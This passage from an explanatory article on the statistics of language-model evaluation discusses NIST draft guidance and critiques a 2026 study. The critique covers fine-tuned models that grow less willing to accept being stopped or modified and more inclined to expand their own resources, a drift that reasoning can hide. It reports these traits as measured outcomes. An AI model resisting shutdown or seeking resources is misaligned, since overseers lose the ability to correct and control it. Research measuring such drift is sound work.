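The item-level data should include one row for each scored answer. Chandrahas's library accepts a table with columns for the question, the model and the score, plus optional columns for the benchmark subset and repeated answers. These columns are enough to compare two finished models, but there is no column for the training run. If a team trained a model five times and put the run numbers in the column for repeated answers, the five separately trained models would look like five answers from one model.

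A better file for this study would have columns for condition, training seed, trait, prompt, cluster, repeat number, sampling seed, judge, version of the judge's instructions, and score. Readers could then repeat the statistical tests with a different unit of replication, or look for seeds the team accidentally reused. If the team also keeps the text of the answers, other researchers can rescore them with a better judge.

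### What official guidance asks for

Researchers have known about these problems for years. Chandrahas cites a 2018 survey by Dror and colleagues, which found that computational linguistics papers routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests. Official guidance on evaluating language models is much newer.

The US standards institute, NIST, published a draft called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance in three parts: choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to the initial draft in July, so a final version had probably not appeared by then.

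Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft names two sources of variation, the random sampling of answers and the hypothetical sampling of test questions. The comment adds that prompt format and task conditions can cause further variation that the analysis may not account for. Evaluators should "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and qualify their claims.

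The two named sources are enough for a claim about how one finished model performs, if its answers can be checked against an answer key. The hypothetical team's claim is about a training dataset, and its scores depend on a judge, so it needs more than those two.

The Princeton researchers have a good reason for wanting evaluators to run each task several times and report how much the results vary on each task. Suppose two agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) each have a 70% success rate on 100 tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 70 tasks, while the second has a 70% chance on every task. A single run can't distinguish them. With five runs per task, the number the researchers use, the first agent gets the same result every time on all 100 tasks. The second does so on only about 17, because 0.7^5 + 0.3^5 = 0.17. A user could avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks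 it fails, but couldn't avoid the second agent's failures this way because it can fail on any task.

However, reporting more measures creates more comparisons. The Princeton researchers evaluated 14 models with twelve measures of reliability. Testing every pair of models on every measure would take 91 × 12 = 1,092 tests, with about 55 false positives expected at the 5% level if the models were equally reliable. Their comment does not discuss correcting for this. A better report would use the twelve measures to describe each model, and test only the differences that a stated decision depends on.

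The International Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote its document for independent evaluators. The document covers automated tests of ability and explicitly excludes the interpretation of results and evaluations of how models tend to behave. The invented study of sycophancy therefore falls outside its scope, but some of its advice still applies, including using the same scoring criteria and graders for all models and checking automated marks against human judgements on a representative sample.

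Evaluators often make hidden comparisons by adjusting prompts over several runs to find out what a model can do at its best. The Network also asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This record matters most when evaluators try more prompts with one model than with another.

NIST has since started work on another type of evaluation. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a new draft from 24 November to 22 February.

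### How one recent study holds up

Jerry Kaplan's October 2026 paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports enough about its measurements for readers to check many of its claims. Kaplan wrote it because studies of changes in model behaviour usually report single rates without analysing their errors. He calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power would take about 4,000 independent replies from each model, but one well-known evaluation has only eight questions.

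Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers in the training data from 0% to 100%. The 0% condition is the baseline, like the invented team's neutral data.

He then measured whether a model declines chances to expand its own resources or role, whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. The first two traits each have 30 questions in six wordings, and the third has 35 questions in a single wording. A judge model marks each reply, and the results below are differences from the baseline in the percentage of aligned answers. The confidence intervals come from resampling whole questions.

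#### What the null test can detect

Before looking for real changes, Kaplan tested whether his method would find changes where none existed. The model in each of 40 conditions answered every prompt twice, and he compared the two sets of answers. The same model produced both sets, so the true difference was zero, and about two of the 40 intervals for each measure should have excluded zero by chance. Two excluded zero for self-interest, one for accepting oversight, and none for harmful requests.

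If the tests were independent, three exclusions out of 120 are consistent with an error rate from about 0.9% to 7%. This is good evidence that Kaplan estimated the randomness of the answers correctly.

But the null test would probably have succeeded even if he had ignored the dependence between wordings. When one model answers twice, its tendency to do well or badly on a question is the same both times and cancels, leaving only independent sampling noise. When he compares two models, the effect of the training can vary from question to question, so the results for six wordings of one question are correlated.

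In Kaplan's comparison of Qwen's 100% and 0% conditions with reasoning switched off, this dependence tripled the variance. An analysis that ignored it would have a standard error too small by a factor of √3. If there were no true average difference, clustering that strong would raise the analysis's false positive rate from 5% to 26%. The analysis could still pass the null test, so Kaplan's null test doesn't show that he avoided this error. He did avoid it, by resampling questions.

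The null test also can't detect a judge that treats two conditions differently. Kaplan writes that the test directly shows the judge's biases cancelling, but it shows this only for two sets of answers from the same model. He gets better evidence by rescoring the replies with a different judge, which showed the same harmful changes in self-interest, and by setting aside replies that took no clear position. With reasoning off, the drop in aligned self-interest answers at 75% harmful data shrank only from 30.4 to 27.5 points.

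#### New questions after the search

Kaplan chose two of his three traits after a preliminary search across seven. In that search, the rate of aligned answers in the 100% condition was about 18 points below the baseline on self-interest and about 16 points below it on accepting oversight. He then wrote new questions for both traits and reported only the results from the new questions.

On new questions, the drop in self-interest shrank to 12.1 points and the drop in accepting oversight to 2.7. The preliminary results would have made the second effect look about six times as large. New questions can't rule out luck in the training runs, but a second run with 100% harmful data gave almost the same result for self-interest, a drop of 12.4 points.

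#### Corrections and detectable changes

The paper doesn't mention any correction for testing many training mixtures and several traits, but a correction wouldn't change the main findings. With Qwen's reasoning switched on, Kaplan made 12 comparisons with the baseline on self-interest, and five of the intervals exclude zero. The smallest of these differences relative to its standard error is 8.7 points, or about 3.6 standard errors. That exceeds the 3.2 required by a Bonferroni correction for all 36 comparisons (12 on each of three traits).

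Correction would matter for three marginal results: a 5.0-point improvement after fine-tuning on correct medical advice (with reasoning off), a 6.1-point decline after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, and a 2.8-point difference between two servers running the same model. Their intervals imply p-values of about 0.03, 0.01 and 0.04. A Bonferroni correction for as few as five comparisons would leave none of them significant. Kaplan also found that none remained significant when he excluded the replies that took no position.

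He also chose each experiment's main comparison before running it and labelled later analyses as exploratory. This is good practice, though the paper cites no public record of those plans.

For comparisons that found little or no change, Kaplan gives the minimum detectable effect, which ranges from 2.5 points for one self-interest comparison to 23.3 points for one on harmful requests. Without these figures, readers could mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no change. For example, with reasoning on, fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered Qwen's refusals of harmful requests from 87.1% to 78.6%. That drop was not significant, but with only 35 questions the study could easily have missed a real drop of that size.

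The reported changes also depend on how Kaplan handled unfinished replies. When Qwen used up its token limit while reasoning, he discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. This happened at least once on 30% of prompts in the 0% condition and 40% in the 100% condition. At 75% harmful data, the drop on self-interest was 1.2 points with this method. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the drop was 4.4 points and its interval excluded zero. Chance could explain the gap between the two estimates, but the discarded replies may have contained some of the effect.

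#### What the training seeds can support

Most of Kaplan's conditions have one training run, all with the same seed. He used a second seed only for Qwen at 75% and for both models at 100%. The table shows some of the changes in self-interest for Qwen with reasoning on.

| Harmful training data | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 0 | none |
| 75% | −1.2 | −2.3 |
| 90% | −8.7 | none |
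| 100% | −12.1 | −12.4 |

The evidence for a sharp change at high shares of harmful data is fairly strong. All seven runs with up to 75% harmful data fell by 2.3 points or less, and all five runs with 90% or more fell by at least 8.7 points. If the share of harmful data had no effect and the 12 runs were interchangeable, the probability that the five runs with the most harmful data would have the five largest drops would be 1/792.

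The location of the change is less certain. The first seed places it between 75% and 90%, but the second narrows it only to between 75% and 100%. Kaplan acknowledges that the location depends on single runs.

The smallest detectable changes also don't account for variation between training runs. For the 75% condition, the smallest detectable change in self-interest is 3.2 points, but this applies only to the two models he trained. Qwen's repeated runs differed by only 1.1 and 0.3 points, but two pairs are too few to rule out a standard deviation of 3.6 points between runs. If the standard deviation were that large, comparing two single runs could reliably detect only changes of at least about 2.80 × √2 × 3.6 = 14 points, however many questions he asked.

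This limits the paper's most striking result. When Qwen was trained on 75% harmful data, its rate of aligned answers on self-interest was 30.4 points below the baseline with reasoning off, but only 1.2 points below with reasoning on. Kaplan tested the same trained models both ways, so differences between training runs can't explain the contrast. He can therefore say with confidence that reasoning hid most of the change in those models. But the paper reports no second run at 75% with reasoning off, so it doesn't show how often other training runs would produce the same contrast.

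The greatest weakness in the seed design is that Kaplan trained the baseline only once for each model. If that run was 2 points more aligned than usual, every change in the table is 2 points too negative. He also had to compare his second-seed results with a baseline trained on the first seed, so they aren't matched pairs. One more baseline run for Qwen would have given him matched pairs at both 75% and 100%. Two pairs would still be too few for a useful test by seed, because a t-test on two differences requires an average 12.7 standard errors from zero to reach significance.
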